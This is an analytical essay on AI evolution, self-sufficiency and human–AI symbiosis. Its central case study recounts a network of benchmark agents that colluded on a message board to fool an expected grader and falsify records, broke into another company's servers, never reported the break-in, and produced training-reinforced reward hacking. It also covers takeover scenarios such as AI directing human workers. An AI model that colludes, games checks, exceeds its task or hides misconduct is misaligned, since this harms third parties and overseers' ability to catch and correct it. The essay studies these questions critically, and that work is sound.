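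Computer viruses are weak evidence about self-copying programs that evolve, because most of them, as *The Selfish Machine* acknowledges, copy themselves without mutating. Older worms also couldn't work out a new method of attack when the first one failed. Scientific American reports that researchers have now built a prototype worm that runs on easily accessible AI models, so worms may behave differently in the coming decades.

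A reader of Boudry's essay offered a better reason for reassurance, which is that every processor has an owner who wants it for something else. A tiny computer worm can run unnoticed on an old office computer, but a large AI model needs expensive chips and a lot of electricity. It would need far more of both to train its own successors, and somebody would probably notice the cost. This protection is weaker for small models, and it would shrink if AI systems found ways to do more with less computing power.

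Boudry also argues that parasites rarely wipe out their hosts and predators rarely kill all their prey. He acknowledges that humans drove several species of large animals to extinction, but sets this exception aside because those animals were no match for human intelligence, while feral AI would face domesticated AI fighting on our side. That reply assumes that the domesticated AI stays loyal and is strong enough to defend us, so his argument that we would survive feral AI depends on his argument for domestication.

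### What AI still needs from people

AI systems depend on humans to make their chips, which can't be found in nature like the roots and acorns a pig can live on. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at METR, which measures AI abilities, proposed a test for when this dependence would end. Cotra calls an AI population self-sufficient if it could keep making copies of itself indefinitely even if every human suddenly died. It would need robots to maintain its power supply, and eventually to mine quartz, make chips and construct buildings to put them in.

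| What AI needs | What people do now | What could replace them |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Run the factories and their suppliers, often with knowledge that nobody has written down | AI with the same knowledge, and robots |
| Electricity | Operate and maintain power stations and the grid | Control software, and robots for the physical work |
| Repair | Fix varied faults in awkward places | General-purpose robots, or hired workers |
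| Money | Pay for computing and staff | The AI's own earnings, or theft |
| Legal standing | Own the property and sign the contracts | A willing or deceived person or company, or a change in the law |

Money and legal standing would be the easiest to replace, because neither requires a robot. In January, Cotra gave running a profitable vending machine as an example of something Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 couldn't yet do, but it would be unwise to rely on AI staying bad at business. An agent that can earn or steal money can pay for computing and pay someone to sign documents on its behalf.

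AI's physical needs would be much harder to meet without people. AI Impacts, a research group, estimates that the processors that run AI last about five to seven years. If they lasted six years and their ages were evenly spread, a sixth of them would need replacing every year. Without people to run it, the power grid would probably fail long before the processors wore out.

New chips come from one of the most complicated supply chains ever built. *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation that followed Cotra's post, between her and Timothy B. Lee, a journalist who covers AI, discusses the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC, whose capacity AI companies are already straining. Lee thinks that if everyone in the chip industry vanished, leaving the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because so much depends on people who know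 that a particular machine needs a particular setting. Cotra replies that companies have a financial reason to train AI on exactly this knowledge. A sufficiently capable AI might also work it out by trial and error.

Repair depends on robots, and Cotra and Lee agree about robots more than their forecasts suggest. Cotra thinks it more likely than not that AI will be self-sufficient within ten years. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20, and his median guess is 50 years. Manufacturers already make thousands or tens of thousands of humanoid robots, which so far aren't very useful. If they made 10,000 a year and doubled output annually, they would have made 100 million in a little over 13 years. Lee allows 10 to 20 years to go from a good prototype to that many robots.

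Cotra and Lee disagree about whether that clock has started. Cotra suspects that the robots' bodies are nearly good enough and that better AI will make them useful. Lee thinks their hands are too clumsy and that they break down too soon. If each robot lasted only a week, keeping 100 million at work would take 5.2 billion new ones a year. Lee also remembers sidewalk delivery robots that worked well six years ago and still aren't everywhere, for reasons that had little to do with missing technology. He expects machines to do 95% to 99% of many jobs while people do the rest.

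AI Impacts concludes that an AI system which killed everyone today would also kill itself. To survive, it would first have to practise running chip factories and a power grid, which people could spot much more easily than a hidden motive. This is a good argument against sudden extermination by AI that plans ahead. It applies less to a population shaped by natural selection. Selection has no foresight, so a lineage could spread for a while by using up what it depended on.

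AI's dependence on people also doesn't show that people would stay in control. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over the world and hold it while still depending on people for important physical work. They might direct workers through cameras and earpieces, which Lee thinks could become possible a decade or more before robots can do everything. He estimates that such a society would need tens of millions of people, whereas Cotra can imagine a few thousand, with robots doing nearly all the work.

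The number of people AI needs matters because people can use its dependence against it only if enough of them refuse to work. Cotra guesses that AI needs tens of millions of people today, far too many to coerce in secret. If it needed only a few thousand, it could rely on frightened or willing helpers. Lee hopes that people wouldn't accept orders from an AI through an earpiece. But many people already work for owners they have never met, and an AI system that paid their wages through an ordinary company might not have to tell them who was in charge.

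## Today's agent networks as test cases

Hendrycks and Boudry argue mostly about AI systems that nobody has built yet. But in July 2026, a network of AI agents formed against its developer's intentions and broke into another company's computers. OpenAI, which was running the agents, and Hugging Face, the company they attacked, have each published an account. Researchers at METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, wrote a third after OpenAI invited them to investigate.

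Together, these accounts make it possible to apply the earlier questions to a real case. Did anything in the network vary and get passed on, and did selection act on it? Which of the four abilities (to see, correct, stop and decide what comes next) did people lose, and did they get them back?

### How the network formed

The agents were taking a test called ExploitGym, which measures how well a model can break into software. Each agent had to retrieve a hidden piece of data, the "flag", by exploiting one specified flaw in a target program. From 7 July OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, some with enough computing budget to run for days. It intended to keep them isolated from one another and from the internet. It had also turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure the most the models could do.

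Some of the tasks were unintentionally impossible because the specified flaw didn't allow a break-in. OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any model. These make up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one.

The agents installed software from a shared store on OpenAI's network, where they could see traces of one another's activity. On the evening of 8 July, an agent that called itself PHASEONE10841 concluded that its task was impossible and left a request for ideas in the store. Others replied, and within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. By the end of 13 July, roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and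 collaboration*). This was clearly a network, although most agents never joined it. Even if OpenAI launched only 20,000 agents, the 1,200 were just about 6% of them.

Within hours, agents on this message board had worked out how to produce the right flag for any task. They could have submitted it and passed. But they had read the paper describing the test, and inferred from it that another AI system would review the record of their work and fail any agent that had found the flag by the wrong route. OpenAI ran no such check, but most of what the agents did next was an attempt to fool the reviewer they expected.

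The attack on Hugging Face grew out of that attempt. Agents were looking there for records of other runs of the test, which might show how the scoring worked. On 10 July one of them found working Hugging Face credentials that had leaked onto the internet, and early the next morning it got the company's servers to disclose private data. Hundreds of agents stopped what they were doing and joined in, about 700 in all. Of the 533 that had been on the board for at least four hours beforehand, more than 90% took part.

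Wijk and colleagues had AI classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It labeled 97 as interested in the scorer, 89 as interested in solutions or other agents' records, and 21 as mentioning helping other agents. The investigators didn't have time to check these labels carefully, but the results are consistent with Hugging Face's own observations. Adrien Carreira, who worked on its technical review, told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously.

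OpenAI found that its agents had run commands on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reported no evidence that anyone had tampered with the public models the company hosts. Such tampering might have harmed everyone who downloads them.

### Loyalty among copies

The agents shared discoveries even when this didn't help with their own tasks, and Wijk and colleagues didn't notice any that tried to benefit from others' work without contributing. About ten hours after the board began, an agent arrived with the same task as PHASEONE10841 and a much larger budget. PHASEONE10841 passed on its notes, and the newcomer then sent hundreds of assignments to other agents. It was the most prominent organiser for a time, but it accounted for only about a tenth of all assignments on the board while it was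 active.

Some agents risked their own tasks as well as sharing information. Certain experiments were likely to ruin the task of whichever agent ran them, so the organisers looked for volunteers. One message asked a volunteer to go ahead only if it would accept "permadeath". An agent with a large budget left hesitated over a similar request, then wrote in its reasoning, "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational."

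Training is a more likely explanation for this behavior than kin selection, which Hendrycks expects to make AI systems loyal to one another. About 95% of the agents were copies of a single research model, which OpenAI had trained to work with other agents through an official tool. OpenAI believes that the habit carried over to unofficial channels. Although cooperation among these copies looks rather like kin selection, kin selection works because the relatives who receive help leave more offspring, and there is no sign that a ruined test run led OpenAI to make more copies of any model.

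The sacrifices were also smaller than they sound. Recruiters looked for agents that had little budget left, or that believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing the flag, so the cost *c* in Hamilton's rule was close to zero. The agent that first proposed one of these experiments dropped its own version minutes before submitting its answer, because it judged the risk to its score too high.

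The agents' coordination was sometimes impressive and sometimes poor. They developed conventions for claiming a job, putting work on hold and vetoing a plan, but one agent gave the others about 40 seconds to veto a risky proposal and then treated their silence as consent. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, the agents never achieved their main aim, a general way past the imagined examiner, during the days studied.

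Hendrycks suggested that AI systems might restrain a rogue among them, as human groups restrain would-be tyrants. In one small example from the board, an agent that had gained access to an email account asked the others whether it could write to a researcher for permission to see some data. Another agent vetoed the plan as social engineering, and the first complied. But the agents as a group did not object to the break-in itself. One refused to take part, while many others noted that the attack was outside their task and carried on. "However task impossible, peers doing it," one of them reasoned. "We should continue." On that evidence, the presence of other agents made misconduct easier more often than it prevented it.

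### When people could have stopped it

PHASEONE10841's board wasn't the first. On 12 May, an agent in a training run had left a note in the same kind of store asking others to upload a missing file, and by the next day agents were finding such notes and adding to them. OpenAI had several chances to notice how this behavior was developing.

| Date | What people noticed | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
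| About 26 May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using a message board, and some forbidden internet access | The activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool raised an alert, which staff traced to agents taking ExploitGym | On-call staff advised that they didn't need to stop the run |
| 4–6 July | The store crashed, and staff found that someone had gained administrator access | OpenAI rebuilt the store, which erased the messages, and resumed testing on 7 July |
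| By 13 July | Hugging Face detected the break-in | It locked the agents out |
| 19–20 July | An alert led OpenAI to its own agents | It stopped the tests and shut down the board |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI reviewed the models involved | It shut them down and locked away their weights |

Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes this as a failure to act on several warnings. The messages sat in ordinary storage, and the agents wrote out their reasoning in text that people could have read. Some staff saw the board in May and June, but OpenAI admits that the board's significance wasn't apparent to the leaders responsible for responding to incidents.

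On 16 July, Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it. The next day OpenAI, a Hugging Face customer, asked whether its data had been affected. OpenAI linked the attack to its own agents only on 20 July, when investigators found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files after an alert that agents were attacking OpenAI's systems. This was 23 days after on-call staff had let the June run continue.

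No agent warned anyone. Wijk and colleagues searched about 1,300 transcripts and found only three to six agents that considered it. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task, and others that they had no way to reach a person, though they didn't look for one.

People never lost the ability to stop the agents, but they used it late. They were also lucky, because activity had already fallen sharply when Hugging Face cut off the remaining agents. Around 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents on the board stopped running at once, and by early that morning all eleven agents that the investigators' AI had identified as the attack's main coordinators were gone. Wijk and colleagues don't know why, but they suspect that some outside process ended the runs.

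The speed gap affected the defenders too. Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes the company's later reconstruction, which covers about 17,600 actions over five days. At three minutes per action, one person would need 880 hours, or 22 working weeks, to review them. Hugging Face used AI and finished in hours what it says would usually take days. It first tried leading commercial models, but their safeguards blocked the request because they could not distinguish a victim studying an attack from an attacker. The company then turned to GLM-5.2, a model whose weights anyone can download. Müller and colleagues see open weights as a reason to doubt that people can control what AI becomes, but in this case open weights gave the defenders a tool that nobody could withhold.

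Wijk and colleagues also had to rely on AI, and the model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, was one of the two involved in the attack, accounting for about 5% of the agents. They caught it siding with the attackers, apparently without lying. In one case, an agent had submitted a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The AI summarising the episode didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second AI, asked to check, suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, since other agents had approved the change.

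This affects how far to trust one of the more reassuring findings, that agents tried constantly to fool the automated scorer but very rarely seemed to be hiding from people. OpenAI reached much the same conclusion from its own review. It may well be right, but an AI reader that shares the attackers' outlook is a poor judge of whether they were being sly. (OpenAI also set the dates that the outside investigation covered, agreed on its questions with the investigators, and could remove non-public information from the report. The investigators state that, except where they note it, nothing important to their conclusions is missing.)

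### A warning, or lax security?

A sceptic can explain all this without claiming that AI is escaping human control. OpenAI trained a model to be persistent and to work with others, gave copies of it impossible hacking tasks with the safeguards off, and connected them to a poorly secured store. The agents did more or less what their training had prepared them to do. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* takes a similar view of the security failures and draws familiar lessons, such as isolating any machine that runs untrusted code and keeping credentials short-lived. It finds the attacker's speed and autonomy new, but not its techniques.

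One of the investigators calls the incident a major warning shot, and possibly the last one people will get (*The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Planned Obsolescence).

The sceptic is right that training encouraged the agents' behaviour. When OpenAI reviewed the research model's training runs, it found that cheating and attempts to get round the limits of the environment had increased as training went on, because training had rewarded them. In one task, an agent had to recreate a piece of software without seeing the original. It broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and received a reward, which reinforced the break-in. This explanation isn't very comforting, because OpenAI hadn't meant to reward break-ins and only discovered that it had when it looked back. OpenAI describes the agents' actions as "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

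It also bears on Boudry's claim that a chatbot's future copying doesn't depend on whether its deception works. The reward for copying that software did depend on the trick working, and OpenAI then copied the weights that the training produced. So a developer can breed for cheating unintentionally if its test rewards cheating as success. Boudry would point out that this is still breeding, and OpenAI was able to stop, but it is less clear that OpenAI knew what it was breeding.

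The evidence on containment is mixed. After the July outage, OpenAI closed the routes the agents had used, and within two days of the restart other agents had found another way onto the internet through flaws nobody had known about. This is a reason to worry about any defence that depends on patching known holes. But OpenAI later removed the store from the agents' environment, a blunt remedy that requires no new science. It also estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in.

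OpenAI calls the incident an "outlier scenario" and reports that its models can be over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure in the same test when they run with the software and instructions that customers get. That figure is preliminary and comes from the company's own experiments. Even if it holds up, a company that runs a hundred times as many agents would have about as many that misbehave as before, and it took only one agent to leave the first note in this network.

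Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement before it knew whose agents were responsible. Its chief executive, Clement Delangue, later said "we strongly believe there was no malicious intent" on OpenAI's part, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The article said the case would probably still raise questions about liability. Hammond and colleagues had warned of cases like this, where the harm is clear but nobody intended it.

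I think the sceptics explain well why this happened at OpenAI in July, but the investigator is right that their explanation doesn't make it unlikely to happen again. Wijk and colleagues note that agents from other companies have also set up improvised message boards.

### What passed from one agent to the next

The agents were hardly an evolving population. Almost all were identical copies of one model, and their numbers grew because OpenAI launched more of them on 10 and 11 July. If anything evolved during those days, it was their messages to one another.

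The agents' mailboxes on the board came in variants, some agents copied them, and they spread at different rates. On 9 July, one agent created a personal folder and asked others to leave messages in it, but nobody did. About five hours later, another agent had the same idea because the main list of messages had grown too long, and its folder was used. Other agents made folders of their own. One of them recorded in its reasoning that it was copying the convention from a folder that had existed for only seven minutes, and its own folder eventually held 124 entries.

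A method for falsifying parts of an agent's own record also spread, eventually appearing in at least 96 transcripts. At least three agents seem to have found such a method slightly earlier, but no others adopted it from them. The agent whose method spread had posted a ready-to-use version, while the other inventors whose runs continued apparently hadn't. If that is why it spread, methods that were easy to copy had an advantage on the board, much as RNA that copied quickly did in Spiegelman's test tubes. Wijk and colleagues offer this explanation only as a possibility, and warn that the reconstructed times may be wrong.

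Such patterns are also hard to attribute to inheritance, because copies of one model tend to find the same solutions to similar problems. Wijk and colleagues believe that the second mailbox was invented independently of the first. When PHASEONE10841 set up its board, it didn't know that other agents had set up a different one five hours earlier. A habit can therefore appear in many near-identical agents without spreading from one to another. Distinguishing inheritance from independent invention requires knowing which agents had read what, and the investigators could trace this for only a few conventions.

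Some habits did outlast the agents that started them. OpenAI erased every message when it rebuilt the store on 6 July, but two days later agents were using the new store as a message board. OpenAI points out that the research model had been trained while the earlier boards existed. The model had probably learned the habit of looking for messages during that training.

On 19 July, by contrast, agents running on a different internal model, with different later training, came across keys and code that earlier agents had left in the store, and used them to regain administrator access. They got this ability from the store rather than from their weights.

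This makes a network harder to clean up than a single model. Developers have to remove both the messages and the model, because the model keeps whatever it has learned and a later model can read any messages left behind. OpenAI eventually disabled 311 collections of files that agents had used for messages, shut down the research model and others in its family, and stopped training models derived from it. On 29 July, six days after reporting that the family had been shut down, it found one more version still running.

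All of this falls far short of the process that Hendrycks fears, as do Müller and colleagues. The chains of copying that investigators traced had only a few links and lasted days, and nobody has shown that a method which spread on the board made any model more likely to be copied. Nor has anyone shown deceptive agents outcompeting honest ones over many generations, which is the test Boudry set. The longer-lasting changes came through training, where OpenAI decided what to reward, and OpenAI could still lock away the resulting weights.

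## What symbiosis means, and whether people and AI could become one evolutionary individual

The agents on the July message board helped one another while harming a company that had no part in their test. Whether AI is a good partner depends on whose gains and losses we count, and biologists have terms for who gains and who loses. In 1879 the botanist Heinrich Anton de Bary defined symbiosis as "the living together of unlike organisms", which covers a tapeworm in the gut as well as algae in a coral. Some later biologists used the word only for partnerships that benefit both sides, as everyday English still does. Most have since returned to the broader meaning, as Ashford, Cvjetko and colleagues note in *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026).

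### Who gains, and who can live alone

In mutualism both partners gain. In commensalism one gains and the other is unaffected, and in parasitism one gains and the other loses. For an animal or a plant, gaining means leaving more offspring. An AI lineage gains if people or programs make more copies of it or keep the existing copies running longer.

| | AI lineage | People | Invented example |
|---|---|---|---|
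| **Mutualism** | Gains | Gain | A translation model that customers keep paying for because it translates well |
| **Commensalism** | Gains | Notice no difference | A tiny program that copies itself onto idle computers and uses almost no power |
| **Parasitism** | Gains | Lose | A companion chatbot that keeps its subscribers by making them lonelier |

Counting offspring isn't a very good way to measure whether a relationship benefits people. By that measure, a matchmaking app that led to more births but many miserable marriages would count as a mutualist. It makes more sense to ask whether people are healthier, richer, freer or less lonely.

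Partnerships also differ in whether each partner can survive and reproduce alone. A partner that can't is called obligate, and one that can is called facultative. *A New Classification Framework to Understand Evolutionary Transitions in Individuality* (Wilmsen and Kost, 2026) describes how partners come to divide the functions they need to live, and typically lose the ability to exist apart. AI is already an obligate partner, because it needs people to make its chips and run its power stations. People are still facultative partners, though port staff who have forgotten how to draw up a schedule are moving toward being obligate ones.

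Whether a partner is obligate, meaning unable to live without the other, is separate from whether it is helpful. Honeyguides are African birds that lead people to bees' nests and eat the wax left after people take the honey. They help us but can live without us, whereas a tapeworm depends on us completely and harms us.

### What keeps both partners useful

A mutualist that stopped helping its partner would save the resources it spends on helping, so biologists have to explain why more mutualists don't stop. *The Evolution of Cooperation* (Sachs et al., 2004) reviews the explanations. The three that matter most here are that the partners may reproduce together, that they may be able to choose each other, and that one may be able to punish the other for cheating.

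Aphids reproduce together with *Buchnera*, bacteria that live inside them and make nutrients that plant sap lacks. Mothers pass the bacteria to their young, so bacteria that weaken their host soon have fewer aphids to live in.

How much the partners' fates need to overlap depends on what helping costs. Suppose a microbe reaches a fraction *v* of its new hosts through its present host's offspring, and the rest by infecting strangers. Helping the host gives it 30% more offspring, but leaves the microbe 10% worse at infecting strangers. Compared with a rival that doesn't help, the helper's success is

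$$1.3v + 0.9(1 - v) = 0.9 + 0.4v$$

This is greater than 1 if *v* is more than a quarter. Below that, the rival spreads faster, even though hosts would be better off with the helper.

The same reasoning applies to AI. An accounting agent has a high *v* if it spreads mainly because the firms that use it grow and buy more copies. An agent that spreads through advertising, or by copying itself onto strangers' computers, has a low *v*, so its spread hardly depends on whether its current users prosper.

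Being able to switch partners can sustain cooperation even if the partners' fates don't overlap. A reef fish can swim to another cleaner fish if the first one bites it, and a customer can cancel a subscription. But switching suppliers achieves little if every supplier uses the same model.

Soybean roots house bacteria that turn nitrogen from the air into a form the plant can use, and the plant feeds them in return. If the bacteria stop supplying nitrogen, the plant penalizes them. In 2003 Toby Kiers and colleagues replaced the air around some roots with argon and oxygen, so the bacteria had no nitrogen to convert. The bacteria's reproductive success fell by about half, apparently because the plant cut their oxygen supply. Developers similarly penalize a faulty AI model when they retrain or withdraw it. But the plant responds directly to the lack of nitrogen, while developers mostly respond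 to test scores, which can rise without the model becoming more useful.

A partnership can still turn harmful when conditions change. Whistling-thorn trees in Kenya feed ants with nectar and house them in swollen thorns, and the ants swarm over elephants and giraffes that try to eat the tree. In 2008 Todd Palmer and colleagues reported that where fences had kept large animals out for ten years, the trees provided less nectar and housing, and their usual ants began to harm them. A rival ant that didn't need the rewards became more common, and the trees it occupied grew more slowly and died at twice the rate.

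The fences had kept out the enemy that made the ants worth feeding. Likewise, an AI lineage that treated people well while it needed their labour might stop doing so once robots could do the work.

### Partners and parasites that nobody planned

Programs can evolve into either kind of partner without anyone intending it. In Barricelli's experiments of the 1950s, a number copied itself as many cells away as its value, to the right if it was positive and to the left if it was negative. A lone 4 therefore just moved four cells to the right each generation. But if it landed where there was already a −3, it made a second copy, three cells to the left of its starting point. A number could therefore multiply only when other numbers were present. Some groups formed patterns that copied themselves as a whole, which Barricelli called symbioorganisms. Parasites also evolved, which could reproduce only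 beside a host and sometimes destroyed it.

Ashford and colleagues rebuilt the system at a workshop in Copenhagen and extended it to two dimensions. Scattered numbers again formed dense, repeating patterns. The group counted numbers but didn't track individual patterns, so the claims about parasites and self-repair still rest on Barricelli's own reports, which he lacked the resources to verify rigorously. His larger runs also tended to end with one simple pattern filling the whole world. Change lasted longer when he used different rules in different regions or exchanged pieces between separate worlds.

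Tierra, the digital world that Hendrycks cites, provides better evidence about parasites. The ecologist Thomas Ray, who described it in *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (1991), wrote a self-copying program of 80 instructions and let random errors alter its descendants. One descendant had only 45 instructions and had lost the part that did the copying, so it could reproduce only by running that part of its neighbours' code. Because this program was shorter, it took less time to copy.

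Some hosts became immune, and others evolved a way to capture a parasite's processing time and use it to copy themselves. Later, some programs evolved to reproduce only in groups, by using one another's code, and then cheats evolved that exploited the groups. Both cooperation and cheating were possible because Ray's rules let any program run its neighbours' code. AI agents that load one another's skill files are in a similar position.

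### Licklider's division of labour

J. C. R. Licklider, a psychologist who later helped lay the groundwork for the internet, proposed something much more modest in *Man-Computer Symbiosis* (1960). Although he compared it to the fig tree and the wasp that pollinates it, neither of which can reproduce without the other, his proposal was a division of labour. People would set the goals, think up hypotheses and judge the results, and computers would do the routine work in between. When he tracked his own working hours, he found that about 85% of his "thinking" time went on preparatory tasks such as finding information and plotting graphs.

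The computers in this partnership have no descendants that compete to be copied, so they can't evolve into parasites. But Licklider didn't expect the partnership to be permanent. He thought machines might eventually outdo the human brain at most things, and that the partnership might last 10 years or 500. AI agents now also propose hypotheses and check results, two tasks he assigned to people.

### Is some AI already parasitic?

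Social media feeds are the most familiar candidate. A recommendation system predicts which posts someone is most likely to click on, share or keep watching, and shows those first. If the company keeps whichever version of the system holds people's attention longest, it is selecting for attention, which may not benefit them.

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli et al., 2025) compared the posts that Twitter's algorithm picked for people with the latest posts from accounts they followed. The algorithm favoured angry posts and posts hostile to political opponents. People didn't prefer the political posts it picked, though they liked its choices slightly better overall. The same system may therefore be a mutualist when it recommends posts about a hobby and closer to a parasite when it recommends political ones. The company that runs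 the algorithm also gains more clearly than the algorithm does.

Adele Lopez's 2025 LessWrong post *The Rise of Parasitic AI* describes chatbots that had taken on mystical personalities in long conversations. Some of their users then published texts that other people could paste into their own chatbots to bring out a similar personality. On this account, the personality spreads through its users and sometimes weakens their grip on reality.

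*Cognition spaces* (Solé, Seoane and colleagues, 2026) describes a plausible mechanism for this. Ideas used to reproduce only through human minds and institutions, but language models can now easily copy and recombine them, including ideas that don't benefit people. The paper calls a person and an AI system a "humanbot" when they are closely coupled and the person has little control. This can happen when someone is isolated, or too attached to a chatbot that constantly praises them. The paper also sketches equations for how ideas might spread through people and language models, but doesn't test them against data.

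Lopez's evidence is weak. Lopez went looking for the public examples in the post, so they don't show how common such personas are. Some users seem to have been vulnerable beforehand, and might have become unwell even without the chatbot. Similar personas could also have arisen independently in many conversations with the same model, much as OpenAI's agents invented message boards more than once.

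To separate these explanations, researchers could paste one of the published texts into some fresh chats and an equally mystical text by a human author into others, then count how often the persona appeared in each group. To show parasitism, they would also need to find that the users were worse off than similar people, and that passing on the text helped the persona persist.

There is better evidence that attachment can keep a model running. In August 2025, OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o, the model in many of Lopez's cases, then restored it for paying users within days after people who missed it complained. Many of them may have been right that the model was good for them. But complaints like these would protect a harmful model just as well if its users loved it.

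### How two cells became one

Partners whose fates overlap completely can become a single organism. Roughly two billion years ago, a bacterium and another kind of microbe, an archaeon, formed an association that produced the complex cell, from which all animals, plants and fungi descend. The bacterium's descendants are mitochondria, which supply most of a cell's energy. Nearly all of their genes have disappeared or moved to the cell's nucleus. A human mitochondrion has only 37 genes left but needs over a thousand kinds of protein, so it can't live outside the cell.

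Biologists speak of an evolutionary transition in individuality when things that once reproduced separately come to reproduce together, and natural selection then acts on the whole. Genes joined into chromosomes this way, and single cells joined into bodies. According to Wilmsen and Kost, the transition is complete once the parts can reproduce only as part of the whole and selection no longer acts on them individually.

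Two species can benefit each other without becoming one evolutionary individual. The Hawaiian bobtail squid glows with the help of bacteria, but each young squid picks up its own bacteria from the sea. A squid and its bacteria therefore don't form one lineage, and a successful bacterium's descendants might live in another squid.

It is hard to see how joint reproduction could begin, because natural selection can't improve the reproduction of wholes that don't yet reproduce. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, argues that the surroundings can impose joint reproduction, which he calls scaffolding. For example, reeds in a pond could keep colonies of microbes apart, and when one colony died, cells from another could replace it. The colonies would then have something like offspring, though no microbe had evolved a way to produce a colony.

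Rainey, an evolutionary biologist, describes an experiment that did this with two types of bacteria, identical except that one glowed red and the other green. The researchers put equal mixtures into 60 small wells. Every two days they discarded 30 of these communities and started two new ones from each of the others, using about 100 cells for each. When they chose the survivors at random, the green type, which grew faster, had taken over every well after 35 rounds. When they kept the communities closest to an even mixture, both types survived. The bacteria did not need each other, but the rules for copying tied their survival together. Based on mathematical models rather than this experiment, Rainey expects that under such rules the partners would eventually evolve ties of their own, making the rules unnecessary.

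### Could a person and an AI system reproduce as a pair?

Rainey argues that a law could be the scaffold for people and AI if it required everyone to have a personal AI device and parents to copy the contents of theirs onto their children's. If some combinations of person and AI then left more descendants than others, selection would begin to act on the pair. He expects people to become dependent on their devices quickly, and calls such transitions "imminently realizable". Parents already hand down phones with their apps and settings. He also worries that a government or a religious group could tamper with what children inherit.

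Rainey argues that people and AI can adapt to each other quickly because AI learns from people and responds to them. A hammer does neither, which is Rainey's answer to the objection that people have always inherited tools without forming one organism with them.

I think the speed at which AI changes is a problem for the proposal. The bacteria went through 35 rounds in 70 days, but 35 human generations of 28 years would take 980 years, and developers would keep changing the software throughout. Even if each monthly update preserved 99% of what a family's AI had learned from the parents, only about 3% would be left after 28 years. Selection would change the pairs far less than developers would. A law could ban the updates, but few parents would want their child to rely on software from before the child was born.

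In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (PNAS, 2025), Rainey and Hochberg argue that people and AI could become one individual as they grow more dependent on each other. Unlike the earlier proposal, theirs doesn't need a device for every child. They suggest that AI could become "a core architectural element of an emerging collective individual", as quoted in the Santa Fe Institute's *Could humans and AI become a new kind of evolutionary individual?* (2025). People would provide reproduction and energy, and AI would be the information centre. The Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence* (2025) lists what Rainey and Hochberg see as early signs, such as AI's influence on people's careers and choice of partner.

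Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, separates three routes to a joint individual, and is stricter about what would count:

- AI that persists and changes but doesn't reproduce, as he describes today's large language models, could alter which people have more children. Unless the combination itself reproduces, it remains largely outside what he counts as an individual.
- AI lineages that reproduce by themselves could form partnerships with people, as the archaeon and the bacterium did.
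- Families could pass AI on to their children, as in his earlier proposal. He considers this the clearest candidate.

He also suggests that businesses could become joint individuals, which seems more plausible to me because a business can be copied much faster than a family. Companies already differ and compete, but they seldom reproduce. Schönfeldt's *A Major Evolutionary Transition in Individuality through Replicating Augmented Collective Intelligence Organisations*, a short paper with preliminary results, explains that training new people and transferring a company's structure takes too much time and money. If AI agents held the company's knowledge, the company could copy them to another city and hire people to work alongside them. Companies that made good copies of themselves would become more common.

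Rainey expects such companies to hire, train and keep people who comply with the AI's routines. But the employees' children would have no obligation to the company and might never work there. Each new copy of the company would recruit new people, much as each squid picks up its own bacteria. So the company and its AI might form a lineage, but the people would be replaceable parts of it. They would lack the protection that an aphid has from its bacteria because the two reproduce together.

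| What a joint individual requires | In the complex cell | People and AI now |
|---|---|---|
| The combinations vary | Cells differ in both sets of genes | Met: people use different AI systems in different ways |
| The combination reproduces | Mitochondria pass to the new cells when a cell divides | Not met: people have children and developers copy models, separately |
| Offspring resemble the parent combination | New cells inherit both sets of genes | Barely met: some children inherit devices, apps or settings |
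| The combination affects reproductive success | Cells with faulty mitochondria do badly | Possibly met: AI influences health and the choice of partner, but its effect on family size is unclear |
| Neither part can reproduce alone | Neither can | Half met: AI needs people, but people don't need AI |
| Something limits conflict between the parts | The nucleus controls most of the genes, and mitochondria usually come from one parent | Partly met: customers can leave, and developers can retrain or withdraw a model |

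The second and third requirements matter most, and using AI more won't satisfy them. *Evolutionary Perspectives on Human-Artificial Intelligence Convergence* compares brain–computer interfaces to the bacterium's move into its host, but a child doesn't inherit a parent's implant. Mental integration wouldn't by itself make people and AI one evolutionary individual either. Shi (2026), in *From evolutionary individuality to cognitive integration*, describes five levels of such integration and finds that the highest, a shared system of memory and thought, is "not established". A person and an AI could share even that system without ever producing offspring together.

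Human history also gives reason for doubt. *Major transitions in sociocultural evolution* argues that human culture may have gone through major transitions without producing new evolutionary individuals. Rainey seems more cautious than he was in 2023. According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *When does a tool become part of an individual?* (2026), his latest paper sets out how we could recognise a merger between people and AI, but doesn't predict one.

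### Would merging protect people?

A merger is attractive because partners that can reproduce only together have little to gain by harming each other. In the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's release, Hochberg calls the prospect "neither anomalous nor necessarily threatening". He points out that many of life's great transitions reduced the autonomy of their parts but eventually produced more complex and stable organisms.

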